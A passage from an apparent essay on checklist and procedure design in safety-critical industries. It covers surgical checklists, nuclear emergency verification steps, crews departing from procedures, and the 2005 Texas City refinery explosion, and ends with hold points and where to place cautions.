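Bell and Swain make the same assumption about an operator who has to visit three levels of the plant. The operator would probably carry no copy of the procedure and would rely on spoken instructions. They assume that anyone who remembers to stop at a level will attempt all the tasks there, so each stop gets one probability of omission, again 0.01. One stop covers ten valves. If the operator could forget each valve separately at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be 9.6 percent. With the valves grouped, there is a 1 percent chance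 of missing all ten.

Each of those valves has a 1 percent chance of being missed, whether or not they are grouped. Grouping makes omissions rarer but larger, so it does little for a critical item unless it also makes the whole group harder to forget. However, a missed group is easier to notice than a single missed item. A supervisor is more likely to see that nobody has been to the pump room than that somebody went there and missed one valve.

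Visual separation should help operators find their place in a list again after looking away. With a blank line and a heading between groups, an operator who knows that the next item is on the control panel has only four lines to search. The best figures on visual separation are for control panels. In Bell and Swain's example, coloured tape around the four injection-valve controls makes it very unlikely that the operator will go to the wrong group. In the handbook, the estimated chance of choosing a wrong control is 0.003 when similar controls differ only in their labels, and 0.001 when the panel arranges them by function. These estimates are for choosing the wrong control, not for omitting a step, and no comparable figures seem to exist for headings or blank lines on a checklist.

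Separation can also fail at the end of a group. Bell and Swain thought that, despite the tape on the panel, an operator might mistake a similar switch for the last of the four valves because it was right beside it. On a checklist, the gap after a group may look like a good place to stop and answer the telephone, but an operator who stops there has to remember that another group follows.

Degani and Wiener recommend printing the completion call as the last item on the checklist, so that everyone in the cockpit knows the list is finished and can turn to other work. On a list divided into groups, a call after each group could name the next one, for example "Panel checks complete, tank checks next". This would prompt the operator to continue at the point where the list is easiest to abandon.

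An operator can skip an item and still say "complete." If the operator doesn't make the call, someone else will notice that the list is unfinished only if they expect to hear it. For an operator working alone, a printed last line that needs a signature is more useful than a spoken call.

### The three pauses in surgery

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist, for example, groups its items by pauses in the work. The team does the "sign in" before the patient goes under anaesthesia, the "time out" before the first incision, and the "sign out" before the patient leaves the operating room. The sign out includes confirming the instrument and sponge counts and the labels on any specimens.

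In *Compliance and Use of the World Health Organization Checklist in UK Operating Theatres* (2013), Pickering and colleagues reported on 294 operations they had observed. Teams attempted the time out group of checks in 87 percent of the operations and the sign out group in only 9 percent. They covered all the information in only a little over half of the time outs.

In *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room* (2015), Russ and colleagues found that teams failed to complete the sign out in 39 percent of cases, mainly because people were unsure when to do it.

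This uncertainty is understandable because the end of an operation is spread over many minutes, whereas the incision is a single event that everyone in the room is waiting for, with the surgeon already at the table. At the end, the surgeon may leave while an assistant closes the wound, the anaesthetist is busy waking the patient, and the nurses are preparing for the next case. Postcompletion errors are also more likely because the operation itself is over.

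These studies did not compare the WHO checklist with a single list of the same items, so they cannot show that dividing it caused the omissions. A missing sign out also doesn't always mean that nobody counted the sponges, because nurses usually have a separate routine for that. The studies do show that teams can easily skip a whole group of items when the pause for it is vaguely defined. In the calculation above, forgetting an extra 0.2 percent of lists was enough to cancel the benefit of shorter ones. Even in the study with the higher completion rate, teams failed to complete the sign out at about 200 times that rate.

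The detergent plant's repeated shutdown check is more like the time out than the sign out, because it is tied to a definite event, the start of the transfer. If the plant moved any checks to the end of the transfer, such as closing the supply valve, it would need to tie them to an equally definite event. "Before signing the batch sheet" would be better than "after the transfer".

### Ticking several steps at once

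A check-off mark keeps the operator's place only if the operator makes it at the right time. The handbook defines correct use as reading one item, doing it and marking it before reading the next. Many people instead do several steps and then tick them all together. The handbook counts this as incorrect use and gives it the same omission estimates as a list without check-off marks.

Swain and Guttmann put the chance that someone fails to use a checklist properly at 0.5. If that figure is right, the average chance of omitting an item on a long list with check-off would be 0.0065, halfway between 0.003 for correct use and 0.01 for incorrect use. A plant that prints boxes on its checklists and assumes the figure for correct use would underestimate omissions by about half.

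Operators who tick items in batches can lose their place. Suppose the operator at the detergent plant leaves the clipboard on the control panel, walks round the tanks to do the first six items, and takes a radio call after the strainer. Nothing has been ticked, so the checklist doesn't show where to resume. The operator misses the sample line, goes on to the dosing tank, then returns to the panel and ticks all six boxes. The only evidence for the fourth tick is the operator's memory of walking past the sample line, which happens on every shift.

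An operator may tick items in batches for a good practical reason, such as needing both hands for the work or having the list in a different room from the equipment. The Energy Institute (2011), a professional body for the energy industry, advises in a briefing note that people usually fail to follow procedures because of faults in the procedures, such as an illogical structure, rather than because of their attitudes. When the procedure is at fault, a reminder to tick each item separately will probably do little. The plant could put the tank items on a small card that the operator carries and leave the panel items at the panel.

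Another remedy is to have the operator write down a reading. The handbook assumes correct use of check-off for items that require this, because the operator needs to be at the instrument to get the number. This would work for the supply tank level and the dose rate. A valve that is either open or closed has no number to copy, but the operator could write the time beside each tick. If six items had the same time, a supervisor could see that the operator had ticked them together. Electronic checklists can keep the operator's place automatically, though many plants still use paper.

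## Nuclear emergency procedures that begin by verifying automatic safety actions

When an important measurement in a nuclear reactor goes past its limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down and starts the safety equipment before the control-room crew acts. The crew then opens the emergency operating procedure, which is a checklist for supervising automation. According to *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 1985), crews verify the automatic actions, follow a fixed logic to choose a recovery procedure, and then carry it out.

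### The first four steps

*Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1983) is a generic guideline from the Westinghouse Owners Group, with blanks where each plant enters its own figures. It covers pressurized water reactors, in which hot water from the core passes through steam generators and boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Each page has two columns. The left column lists what the crew should find, and the right column lists what to do if they find something else. The first four steps, slightly shortened, are as follows:

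| Step | Expected response | Action if the crew does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactor trip | Control rods fully in, trip breakers open, neutron flux falling | Trip the reactor by hand. If it will not trip, go to the procedure for a reactor that is still producing power |
| 2. Turbine trip | All turbine stop valves closed | Trip the turbine by hand |
| 3. Power to the emergency buses | At least one bus live, then all of them | Try to restore power. If every bus stays dead, go to the procedure for a total loss of AC power |
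| 4. Safety injection | Injection started | Decide whether the plant needs it. If so, start it by hand. If not, go to the simpler procedure for a reactor trip |

A trip is a rapid shutdown. The emergency buses supply electricity to the safety equipment. During safety injection, pumps add water to the reactor's cooling system to replace any that has leaked out.

These verification steps also state what to do if the check fails. An operator at the detergent plant who found the high-level shutdown disabled would have to work out what to do next, whereas a reactor operator can read the next action on the same line. In Step 1, the crew checks the lights that show the rods are at the bottom of the core, the breakers, the rod position indicators and the neutron flux, so one failed lamp is unlikely to mislead them.

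### Why these checks come first

The order mostly follows physical dependence. A reactor that is still running makes far more heat than the emergency equipment can remove, so the crew confirms the trip before anything else. A turbine that keeps drawing steam can cool the reactor too fast. The electric pumps further down the list can't run without power. At step 4, the crew determines whether it needs injection, and if it doesn't, it leaves the list for a different procedure.

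The crew can carry out all four steps without knowing what went wrong. The IAEA recommends this for any procedure that crews enter first, because the same immediate actions suit many different events. A wrong diagnosis also doesn't change the checks, so a crew that has mistaken one kind of leak for another will still check the same breakers and buses.

Operators memorise the most urgent steps because finding and reading a procedure takes time. The 1983 guideline marks steps 1 to 14 as immediate actions. When the crew then reads those steps aloud from the page, it gets the set-up redundancy of a challenge-response checklist. But fourteen steps are a lot to remember, and Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981), in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, reported that the typical operator seldom practised each emergency procedure more than once a year.

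Volian's *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (2024) marks only steps 1 to 4 as immediate actions. It is a software company's test copy of the generic guideline, so it is weak evidence of what plants do. The limit is still sensible, because those are the only steps that every reactor trip needs.

Automatic safety systems are also supposed to give the crew time. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) summarizes international requirements that these systems handle foreseen events for 30 minutes without help, so that operators don't jump to a conclusion and intervene wrongly. Operators must still be able to follow what the systems are doing during that time, so verification is a good use of it.

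The crew has that much time only if the automation works. *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information* (Bowman, 2007) discusses an accident analysis for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. In this analysis, the reactor loses its normal feedwater (the water that the steam generators boil) and part of the automatic actuation system fails. An operator then has 15 minutes to start another auxiliary feedwater pump by hand. The deadline for a verification step therefore depends on the failure it is meant to catch.

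The 2006 incident at Forsmark in Sweden shows that no order of checks is perfect. A short circuit outside the plant caused an automatic shutdown and damaged power supplies inside it. Two of the four emergency diesel generators did not connect, and the control room lost the signals showing the control rods' positions. According to Lackman and Söderlund, operators connected the diesels by hand after 22 minutes and could then verify the rod positions. Forsmark 1 is a boiling water reactor with different procedures, but a Westinghouse crew could face the same problem, because some of the indications for step 1 may need the electrical power that the crew does not check until step 3.

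### How the safety functions rank

A crew can complete the opening steps correctly and still face a new failure ten minutes later. For this reason they also monitor the critical safety functions, a short set of conditions that must hold whatever started the emergency. The anonymous wiki page samsinn-wikis' *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* lists six of them:

1. Subcriticality: the chain reaction has stopped
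2. Core cooling
3. Heat sink: the steam generators can carry heat away
4. Integrity of the reactor's cooling system
5. Containment: the building around the reactor is holding
6. Inventory: the cooling system has enough water in it

Westinghouse crews treat this order as a ranking and deal with a threat to a higher function first. The amount of water can come last because a shortage bad enough to endanger the core already counts as a threat to core cooling.

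The IAEA advises that a procedure for restoring a critical safety function should take priority over all others. The procedure only has to protect the function until the crew finds the cause, so it need not be the best response to the particular accident. The crew has to check each function repeatedly and interrupt other work if a reading is bad, which gives these checks priority in a different way from putting them near the top of a list.

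In the 1983 guideline, this monitoring starts at step 28. *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), the Seabrook plant's version, has the crew start at step 27 or on leaving the procedure, whichever comes first. The second condition matters because many crews will leave before step 27. Until monitoring starts, some of the opening steps check the most urgent functions. Step 1 checks subcriticality and step 16 checks the heat sink, and if either check fails, the crew goes to the matching restoration procedure.

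### What verification costs in time

Crews following the 1983 guideline do not look for the cause until steps 23 to 25, when they check whether a steam generator is losing pressure uncontrollably, whether a steam generator tube has broken, and whether the reactor's cooling system is leaking into the containment building. If each of the 22 earlier steps took 15 seconds (an invented figure), the search would start after five and a half minutes. If a tube had broken, radioactive water would be escaping into the steam system during that time.

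A simple calculation helps to decide which checks deserve a place ahead of diagnosis. Let $p$ be the chance that a check finds a failure, $h$ the harm from each minute's delay in finding it, and $t$ the minutes the check takes. Doing check A before check B delays B by $t_A$, at an expected cost of $p_B h_B t_A$. The opposite order costs $p_A h_A t_B$. A should therefore go first if

$$\frac{p_A h_A}{t_A} > \frac{p_B h_B}{t_B}.$$

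Diagnosis fits the formula as a check that always finds something, so its $p$ is 1. Suppose it takes one minute and each minute's delay does one unit of harm, which gives it a score of 1. Suppose also that a verification step takes a quarter of a minute and covers equipment whose undetected failure does 50 units of harm a minute. If the equipment fails to start once in 100 emergencies, the step scores 2 and belongs before diagnosis. If it fails once in 1,000, the step scores 0.2 and can come after diagnosis, even though each failure is just as harmful.

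The formula does not quite fit these procedures, because it assumes that the designer can reorder the checks freely and that the result of one does not affect another. A falling water level in a steam generator could mean a broken pipe or a pump that never started, so verifying the pumps first makes the diagnosis more reliable. Automatic actions can also hide evidence. At step 5 the crew confirms that valves on the steam generators' blowdown and sample lines have closed. At step 24 they look for a broken tube partly by reading the radiation in the blowdown, but a monitor on a closed line may have no fresh water to measure.

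### Giving the remaining checks to a second operator

If another operator is free, that person can do some of the verification during diagnosis. At least two plants arranged their procedures to allow this. *Supplement to Reply to Request for Additional Information* (Walpole, 2008), sent to the NRC, includes the emergency procedures of Indian Point 2, near New York City. The opening steps match the 1983 guideline. Step 5 is to start an attachment called "Automatic Action Verification" while continuing with the main procedure. The attachment has 15 steps on ten pages and ends with a report to the supervisor that it is complete. The procedure does not specify who performs the attachment, but the final report suggests that someone other than the supervisor does.

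| Check | 1983 guideline | Indian Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, turbine, power, safety injection | Steps 1–4 | Steps 1–4 |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps running | Step 7 | Step 6 |
| Auxiliary feedwater flow | Step 16 | Step 7 |
| Safety injection flow | Step 15 | Step 8 |
| Containment isolation valves | Step 6 | Attachment, step 12 |
| Service water pumps | Step 10 | Attachment, step 6 |
| Safety injection valve alignment | Step 18 | Attachment, step 8 |
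| First question about the cause | Step 23 | Step 13 |

The main procedure at Indian Point keeps the checks that water is flowing, and the attachment has most of the checks on individual pumps and valves. The South Texas procedure that Bowman submitted a year earlier also has a separate addendum for verifying the safety injection equipment.

Neither document gives timings, and plants do not seem to have published a comparison of the two arrangements. If each step took 15 seconds, an invented figure, Indian Point's crew would begin diagnosis after three minutes instead of five and a half. The actual time saved could be larger or smaller, because some steps need only a glance and others require someone to realign valves. The table also compares a generic guideline with one plant's version from 25 years later, so it doesn't show when the checks moved or why.

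One risk of working in parallel is that two people may change the same equipment for different reasons. At step 8 of the main procedure, for instance, the crew may deliberately switch off a pump that the person with the attachment would otherwise restart. Indian Point's attachment has a note against repositioning equipment that is out of line because of an operator's action, and it makes an explicit exception for that pump.

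The crew may also move on before the attachment is finished. Step 17 of the main procedure is to check that the attachment is complete, but a crew that finds a leak at step 15 goes to another procedure and never reaches step 17. The main reminder to finish the attachment is then the final report to the supervisor. Indian Point adds a hold point, under which crews should not use the safety-function restoration procedures that follow from monitoring until the automatic action verification is complete.

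Some checks have no fixed place in the list. Indian Point puts two of these on a foldout page: when to stop the reactor coolant pumps, and when to switch the auxiliary feedwater to city water because its tank is nearly empty. The copy that Walpole sent repeats this page opposite every page of the procedure, so the crew can see both checks at any step. This suits conditions that could arise at any time, but someone still has to remember to look.

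### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

When the main feedwater stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators. The crew noticed after about eight minutes and opened the valves, which someone had probably left closed after a test two days earlier. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the crew's confusion. The serious damage came from a relief valve that stuck open and from the crew's decision to reduce water injection.

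Checking that the pumps were running would not have revealed the fault. In the 1983 guideline, the crew checks the pumps at step 7, the flow at step 16 and the valve alignment at step 17, so a crew facing the same fault could spend nine steps believing that the steam generators had water. At Indian Point, the flow check comes immediately after the pump check. If there is room for only one early check on a standby system, the designer should choose one that shows the system is doing its job, as the flow check does here.

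The NRC asked the South Texas plant how operators would know that an auxiliary feedwater pump had worked if its flow gauge was broken. Bowman answered that they could check the pump's running indication, the regulating valve's position, and the steam generator's water level. At Three Mile Island, the pump indication would have been falsely reassuring, and one valve's position does not show whether another valve in the same pipe is closed. A rising water level is better evidence, but it takes longer to appear.

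Standby equipment is hard to supervise because it normally does nothing, so a disabled system looks much like a ready one. The emergency procedure is the last opportunity to find the fault. It's better to find it earlier, when the test ends or during a routine check of valve positions, which would have happened several times in two days. The detergent plant depends on these earlier checks even more, because its tank is already full by the time the shutdown is needed.

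The stuck relief valve was a different problem. A panel light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. Brune and Weinstein (1981), in *Checklist for Evaluating Emergency Procedures Used in Nuclear Power Plants*, later gave their highest rating to cautions that warn operators when a display is an indirect measurement. At step 21 of the 1983 guideline, the crew checks the relief valves and, if one will not shut, closes a second valve in the line. The guideline also has stricter conditions for stopping injection. The crew at Three Mile Island relied heavily on a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. At step 26, the crew must also confirm that the coolant is well below boiling, that the steam generators can remove heat, and that the pressure is high enough and not falling.

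### Rules for the order of steps

Before plants rewrote their procedures, Fuchs and colleagues evaluated nine plants' procedures for handling small leaks of reactor coolant, some of which were more than 100 steps long. They found cautions that were not next to the steps they applied to, actions that were not grouped under headings, and missing or incomplete provisions for verification. They recommended writing two versions of each procedure, one more detailed than the other.

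Brune and Weinstein wrote their checklist for NRC inspectors after analysing 890 reports of operator errors from 1975 to 1978. They rated each feature of a procedure from A to D by its likely effect on operators' performance. These ratings are judgements, not measured error rates. Several of the features concern the order of steps:

| Feature of the procedure | Rating |
|---|---|
| Steps whose order matters are in the correct order | A |
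| In a conditional instruction, the condition comes before the action | A |
| The procedure has a reminder for any action that the operator must do later or repeat | A |
| Steps with a fixed order carry a mark | B |
| Cautions stand immediately before the steps they apply to | B |
| The operator can record that an automatic action took place | B |
| The operator can record that actions done from memory took place | B |

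For the top item, the inspector watches an experienced operator walk through the procedure, because a sequence that looks right in writing can still be wrong in the control room.

The 1983 guideline follows the advice on cautions, which leads to some repetition. For example, a caution about losing outside power after the crew has reset the safety injection signal appears just before step 33, the planned reset. It also appears before step 19, because a crew that has lost cooling to a reactor coolant pump may have to reset the signal there.

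According to *Task HF4*, the NRC's summary of the reform, the aim was to give operators procedures for controlling an upset without first diagnosing the event. In December 1982 the NRC required every plant to submit a plan for writing such procedures, and two years later it began auditing the results. In 1986 it warned the industry that many plants did not seem to be developing or implementing the new procedures properly. Until early 1988 its staff mainly checked whether plants kept to their own plans, but a plant could evidently keep to its plan and still have procedures that were hard to use. The staff then began inspecting whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable. The inspections covered 28 plants, and the NRC published the lessons in 1989 as NUREG-1358.

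### When crews departed from the procedure

Engineers wrote the new procedures so that crews could respond correctly by reading instruments and following directions. But when a steam generator tube broke at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on 14 March 1993, the procedure did not lead the crew to the right diagnosis. They reached the step for detecting a broken tube twice, and the radiation monitors were not in alarm either time. Their training discouraged them from repeating the step. They had realized what was wrong, however, and eventually chose a different procedure that let them deal with the leak and diagnose it again.

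*Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) reviews three studies that tested crews in situations like this one, using a full-scope simulator at Halden, Norway. One study included a scenario modelled on Palo Verde, with a broken tube and no radiation alarm. Of 14 Swedish crews, 9 entered the correct recovery procedure without meeting its written entry condition. Across the difficult scenarios in that study, most crews that made such decisions succeeded, while crews that followed the procedures literally usually ran out of time.

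Critics attributed this to Swedish habits, so the next study used five crews from three American plants, where crews normally follow procedures strictly. In one scenario, reactor coolant leaked outside the containment building, and the crew could not isolate the leak with the emergency procedures. Massaiu lists 13 extra diagnoses and actions that a crew might have tried. Three crews did 11 or 12 of them, another did three, and the last did only one.

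The same two crews had more trouble in another scenario, in which the steam generators could no longer remove heat. They spent 137 and 118 minutes cooling the reactor with high-pressure injection, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three, and only they cooled it so far that they risked damaging the reactor vessel. Strict crews were not consistently faster at the main actions either. When staff in the plant asked one strict crew to open some sampling valves so that they could measure radiation, the crew decided to wait until the procedure called for it, then forgot.

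The third study had six crews from the same Swedish plant and counted every intentional action that the current step did not call for. About 60 percent of these actions had good consequences for the plant. Crews that departed from the procedure more often did not perform better or worse overall, but crews that performed better overall tended to make better departures. The bad decisions came from gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

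These results do not measure how often departing from procedures would help in ordinary emergencies. The researchers designed the American scenarios so that following procedures literally would fail at critical points, which favored flexible crews. Five or six crews are also too few to separate the effect of strictness from that of skill, and Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them.

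The departures from procedure that Massaiu describes in detail involved diagnosis, finding leaks and controlling the cooldown. They are not evidence that crews gain anything by skipping the checks on the reactor, the turbine and the power supply, which take little time and apply whatever caused the emergency. Departures were more useful when an expected signal was missing, when several things had failed, or later in an accident, when the procedures became less detailed. Simulator training usually covers about the first hour of an accident, so crews get little practice for the later stage, when they most need their own judgement.

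Massaiu traces the disagreement about how strictly crews should follow procedures to three views that Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) set out in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. The first is that the procedures cover every contingency, so any need to improvise is a fault in the writing. The second is that they do not cover everything but will always prevent core damage, so improvising only adds risk. The third is that crews need their own knowledge to carry out the intent of the procedures. Roth and colleagues found that crews in simulated emergencies had to assess the situation themselves and plan responses that the procedures did not fully cover, which best fits the third view.

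A separate observer could question the diagnosis while the crew follows the steps strictly. The IAEA describes one country where a technical adviser monitors the overall state of the plant and can order the operators to leave their procedure. American plants created a similar post after Three Mile Island. But according to Massaiu, these advisers often help the crew comply with the procedure instead of analysing the plant independently.

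## Start-up checks, hold points and cautions in process plants

Nuclear crews verify safety equipment after it has started, but refinery and chemical crews starting up a unit have to check alarms, level gauges and shutdowns before these have had anything to respond to, often just after technicians have worked on them. The best-documented case of such checks going wrong is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated.

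The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives two estimates of start-up risk. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, puts the ratio at five and says most incidents happen during start-up. The two ratios may measure different things. If a unit spent 2 percent of its time starting up, and incidents were ten times more likely per hour during that time, only 17 percent of incidents would happen during start-up, so the CCPS figure makes more sense as a ratio of total incidents.

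### Why crews depend on checks at start-up

When a unit runs steadily, operators can often spot a faulty instrument because its readings disagree with the others. In an empty unit, a dead alarm is hard to notice because a working one would be silent too. Maintenance can also leave equipment unready for start-up. GATEKEEPER's *Human Error In Procedure Following*, a guidance note for the oil industry, mentions steel plates still blocking pipes, equipment without power, bypassed safety systems and instruments left on manual.

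Level instruments matter particularly during start-up because a vessel has to fill. In steady running, more liquid going in than coming out is a sign of trouble, but during filling it is normal, so the crew needs a reliable level reading to know when to stop.

Before liquid moves, the crew also has to line up the valves by opening or closing each one along the route. GATEKEEPER recommends listing valves in their order along the pipe. ABS Group's *Inadequate Checklist*, from a guide to investigating the causes of incidents, describes an operator who opened only six of the seven required valves. The procedure had no separate check-off space for each valve. This operator missed a single valve, whereas Bell and Swain assumed that operators forget related valves as a group.

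All this comes on top of the ordinary work. At Texas City, one operator at the control board ran three units. BP itself estimated that this took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily. On the day of the explosion, he was also starting up part of one of them.

### The start-up at Texas City

The crew was restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Liquid entered near the middle, and a control valve let the heavier part out at the bottom. A level transmitter measured a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. One alarm used the transmitter's signal, and a second, independent alarm was set slightly higher. The tower also had a sight glass, a window for reading the level directly, but residue had made it unreadable for years.

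Much of what BP required before anyone put liquid into the tower did not happen:

| Required before start-up | What happened |
|---|---|
| A formal safety review by a technical team, with managers' authorization | Nobody held it. The coordinator for the area did not know that it applied |
| Removal of people who were not needed nearby | Nobody did it. This was part of the missing review |
| Test of all control valves | One valve had failed to move on two occasions. The supervisor who knew about it signed that all the valves worked |
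| Test of all alarms and instruments | A supervisor stopped the technicians for lack of time, then initialled the tests as complete |
| Adequate staffing and correction of unsafe conditions | A trainee initialled both on instructions |
| Review of the start-up procedure with the crew | Nobody did it |

Operators had also reported that the level transmitter was inaccurate. Technicians replaced the valves needed to isolate it, but supervisors decided to leave the transmitter itself until after the start-up.

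The night shift filled the tower until the level transmitter read 99 percent. The first alarm sounded, but nobody noticed that the second did not. The night operator who filled the tower did not record which steps were complete. After a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full, the day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. Over the next three hours, the transmitter reading fell to 78 percent while the liquid rose to 158 feet.

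At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower and the relief valves opened. The liquid flowed to an old disposal drum with a stack open to the air and erupted from the top of the stack. The vapour ignited, probably at an idling truck. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in or near trailers beside the unit and injured 180 people.

### Whether another position would have stopped it

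BP's procedure sensibly placed the alarm tests before any liquid entered the tower, but the technicians began them only the day before the start-up, too late to finish them, let alone repair anything. Testing earlier in the month would have allowed more time. However, supervisors put off the transmitter repair even though the work order that would have allowed it dated from 10 March, almost two weeks before the explosion. Early checks are therefore useful only if somebody treats the faults they find as a reason not to start.

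The test itself has to be able to reveal defects. Technicians often tested a similar alarm on the disposal drum by pushing its float up with a rod, which hid a defect in the float. An alarm could pass this test and still fail when liquid arrived.

A check during filling might have revealed that the second alarm had failed. The level was well above that alarm's set point, so a checklist item asking whether both alarms had sounded would have had an obvious answer. But operations staff did not know the set point, because neither the procedure nor their training gave it. The procedure also told the crew to stop filling at 50 percent, below both alarms, so a crew that followed it would never have tested either.

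The most promising place for an extra check was just after the day shift restarted the feed, and the thing to check was the balance of flows. For a tower of height $H$ and volume $V$, the level rises at roughly

$$\frac{H\,(F_{\text{in}}-F_{\text{out}})}{V}.$$

The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, and the tower could hold 154,800 gallons. With nothing leaving, the level would rise by 38 feet an hour. This agrees well with the CSB's reconstruction, in which the liquid rose from about 13 feet to 67 feet in the first 85 minutes. The outlet flow meter wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even at that rate the level should have been rising by 31 feet an hour, while the level transmitter showed it falling.

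The operator could have seen this contradiction without a working level gauge. But the two flows were on different screens, and the procedure did not tell him to compare them or explain how.

Even if the safety review team had overlooked the alarms, the review could have reduced the casualties, because managers would have had to sign that people who were not needed had left the area. The tower might still have overflowed, but most of the dead and injured did not need to be there during the start-up. However, nobody began the review, and nothing in the plant prevented the crew from filling the tower without it.

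### How a hold point works

A hold point is meant to close that gap. The detergent plant's rule that a supervisor must sign for the high-level shutdown before anyone starts the transfer pump could work like this:

1. The procedure names the blocked action, which is starting the transfer pump, and a lock keeps the pump off.
2. The operator completes the checklist and calls the supervisor.
3. The supervisor goes to the panel, reads the shutdown switch, and looks at the record of the last level-switch test.
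4. If both are in order, the supervisor signs and hands over the key. If not, the pump stays locked until someone fixes the fault.
5. The release covers one start. If the shift changes or a technician works on the switch before the pump starts, the supervisor takes the key back and the check begins again.

An operator who forgets a locked hold point cannot start the pump, so forgetting causes a delay instead of an accident. If the operator forgets an ordinary checklist line, the plant still starts, wherever that line appears on the list.

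The person who releases a hold should not be the one whose work it delays. US nuclear quality-assurance rules follow this idea for inspections. The plant's documents must mark each mandatory inspection hold point, and work may not continue past it without a designated representative's consent.

Requiring a named person to release the hold would also have exposed a misunderstanding at Texas City. The shift director left the morning meeting believing the tower would not start that day because the storage tanks seemed full. Nobody told the crew this, and a supervisor told them to go ahead. If the feed valve had needed a key from the shift director, someone would have had to ask for it.

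Step 5 matters for the same accident because the night shift put liquid into the tower, stopped, and left the day shift to resume. A hold that applied only to the first filling would not have stopped the day shift from restarting the feed.

A hold point that exists only on paper is still a procedure, and CCPS ranks procedures as the least reliable kind of safeguard. An interlock, which blocks an action automatically, does not depend on anyone remembering the rule. The Texas City tower had no interlock to cut off the feed when the level in the tower was high. But an interlock depends on its instrument, and one that used the tower's faulty transmitter would not have helped much. Henry Kister, a specialist in distillation towers whom the CSB cites, advises against continuing a start-up without a reliable level indication. Having a reliable indication would make a good condition for a hold point,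 because it covers every way the instruments might have failed.

### When release becomes routine

The person who releases a hold point usually finds nothing wrong. The Texas City tower had 19 start-ups in five years. If one start-up in 100 (an invented figure) had a fault that the check could find, someone who attended every start-up would find one about every 26 years. After a few years of signing for equipment that was always in order, that person could easily stop walking to the panel.

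This can leave the plant worse off than having no hold point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator working alone misses 5 percent of faults. If a supervisor independently misses 20 percent of those that remain, only 1 percent get through both checks. But suppose the operator relies on the supervisor and misses 20 percent, while the supervisor usually signs without looking and misses 80 percent of the rest. Then 16 percent get through, about three times as many as when the operator worked alone. The second signature only helps if both people keep doing their own checks.

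Texas City had this problem in several forms. Supervisors who wanted to start the unit signed for tests they knew were incomplete. Operators could write "not applicable" beside any step and continue in another way. A survey of the site two months before the explosion found that people habitually treated safety procedures as a formality and forgot about an item once someone had ticked it.

ABS Group advises plants not to use checklists instead of supervision, since people can easily fill them in before or after the task. It also recommends reserving checklists for critical tasks. It makes sense to limit hold points in the same way, because a supervisor who has to release fifteen in a morning will probably treat the important one like the rest.

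A plant also needs a way to refuse a release without an argument about the schedule. The supervisors at Texas City had several known faults and a deadline, and they could let the start go ahead by initialling a form themselves. The safety review would have required the operations manager and the process safety manager to authorize the start. They might also have accepted the faulty transmitter, but they would have had to do so knowingly.

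### Checks immediately before a critical step

Nuclear plants and some other industries use the term "critical step" for an action that, if done wrong, immediately causes serious harm and can't be undone. One example is cutting into a pipe that may still be under pressure. Unlike a critical item on a checklist, a critical step is always an action. These industries require workers to stop and check immediately before the critical step, so that nothing can change in between.

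Checking just before the action suits settings that can change after an earlier check, such as an airliner's flaps. It works less well when the check takes a long time. A crew cannot test every alarm in a refinery unit in the last minute before the feed starts. Plant staff can run the long test early, while there is time for repairs, and then confirm just before the feed starts that there is a signed test result and that nobody has touched the equipment since.

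Some accidents have no single critical step. At Texas City, neither starting the feed nor lighting the furnace was irreversible, and for about three hours the crew could have stopped the feed or opened the outlet in time. The danger built up gradually, so one check before the start would have been useful but not enough. When a process can drift towards an accident, the crew also needs to repeat a check while it runs, such as comparing the flows every half hour.

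In the detergent plant, too, an operator who starts the transfer with the shutdown disabled can still stop the pump before the tank is full. The start of the transfer is a good place for the hold point because it is the last moment when the operator is certain to be at the panel, but checking the tank level again during the transfer would add protection that no earlier check can give.

### Where to put a caution

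Procedures often use a caution instead of a check. A caution warns the operator of a hazard or asks for a precaution but usually has no box to tick. In a laboratory study, Wogalter and colleagues (1987) gave people written instructions for a chemistry task, with a warning to wear protective equipment placed either before or after them. More people complied when the warning came first.

That makes sense, because someone who follows instructions in order may finish the task before reaching a warning at the end. The comparison does not show whether a caution in a long procedure should go at the top or beside the step it concerns. Research on product labels gives some reason to put it beside the step. According to The University Record's *Product warning labels*, the researcher Frantz found that people scan a label for the part that helps them do the job and filter out the rest. A caution in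 a general section at the front is easy to filter out. Brune and Weinstein's advice for nuclear procedures also favours putting cautions beside the step.

Making a caution more conspicuous does not seem to substitute for placing it well. Hendricks, Peres and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures*, varied how hazard statements looked and measured whether people took the precaution, first in a laboratory and then in a realistic simulation. Neither boxing nor highlighting the statement increased compliance, and an alert icon was associated with lower compliance in both studies. The guidelines that plants had borrowed from consumer products therefore did not carry over to procedures.

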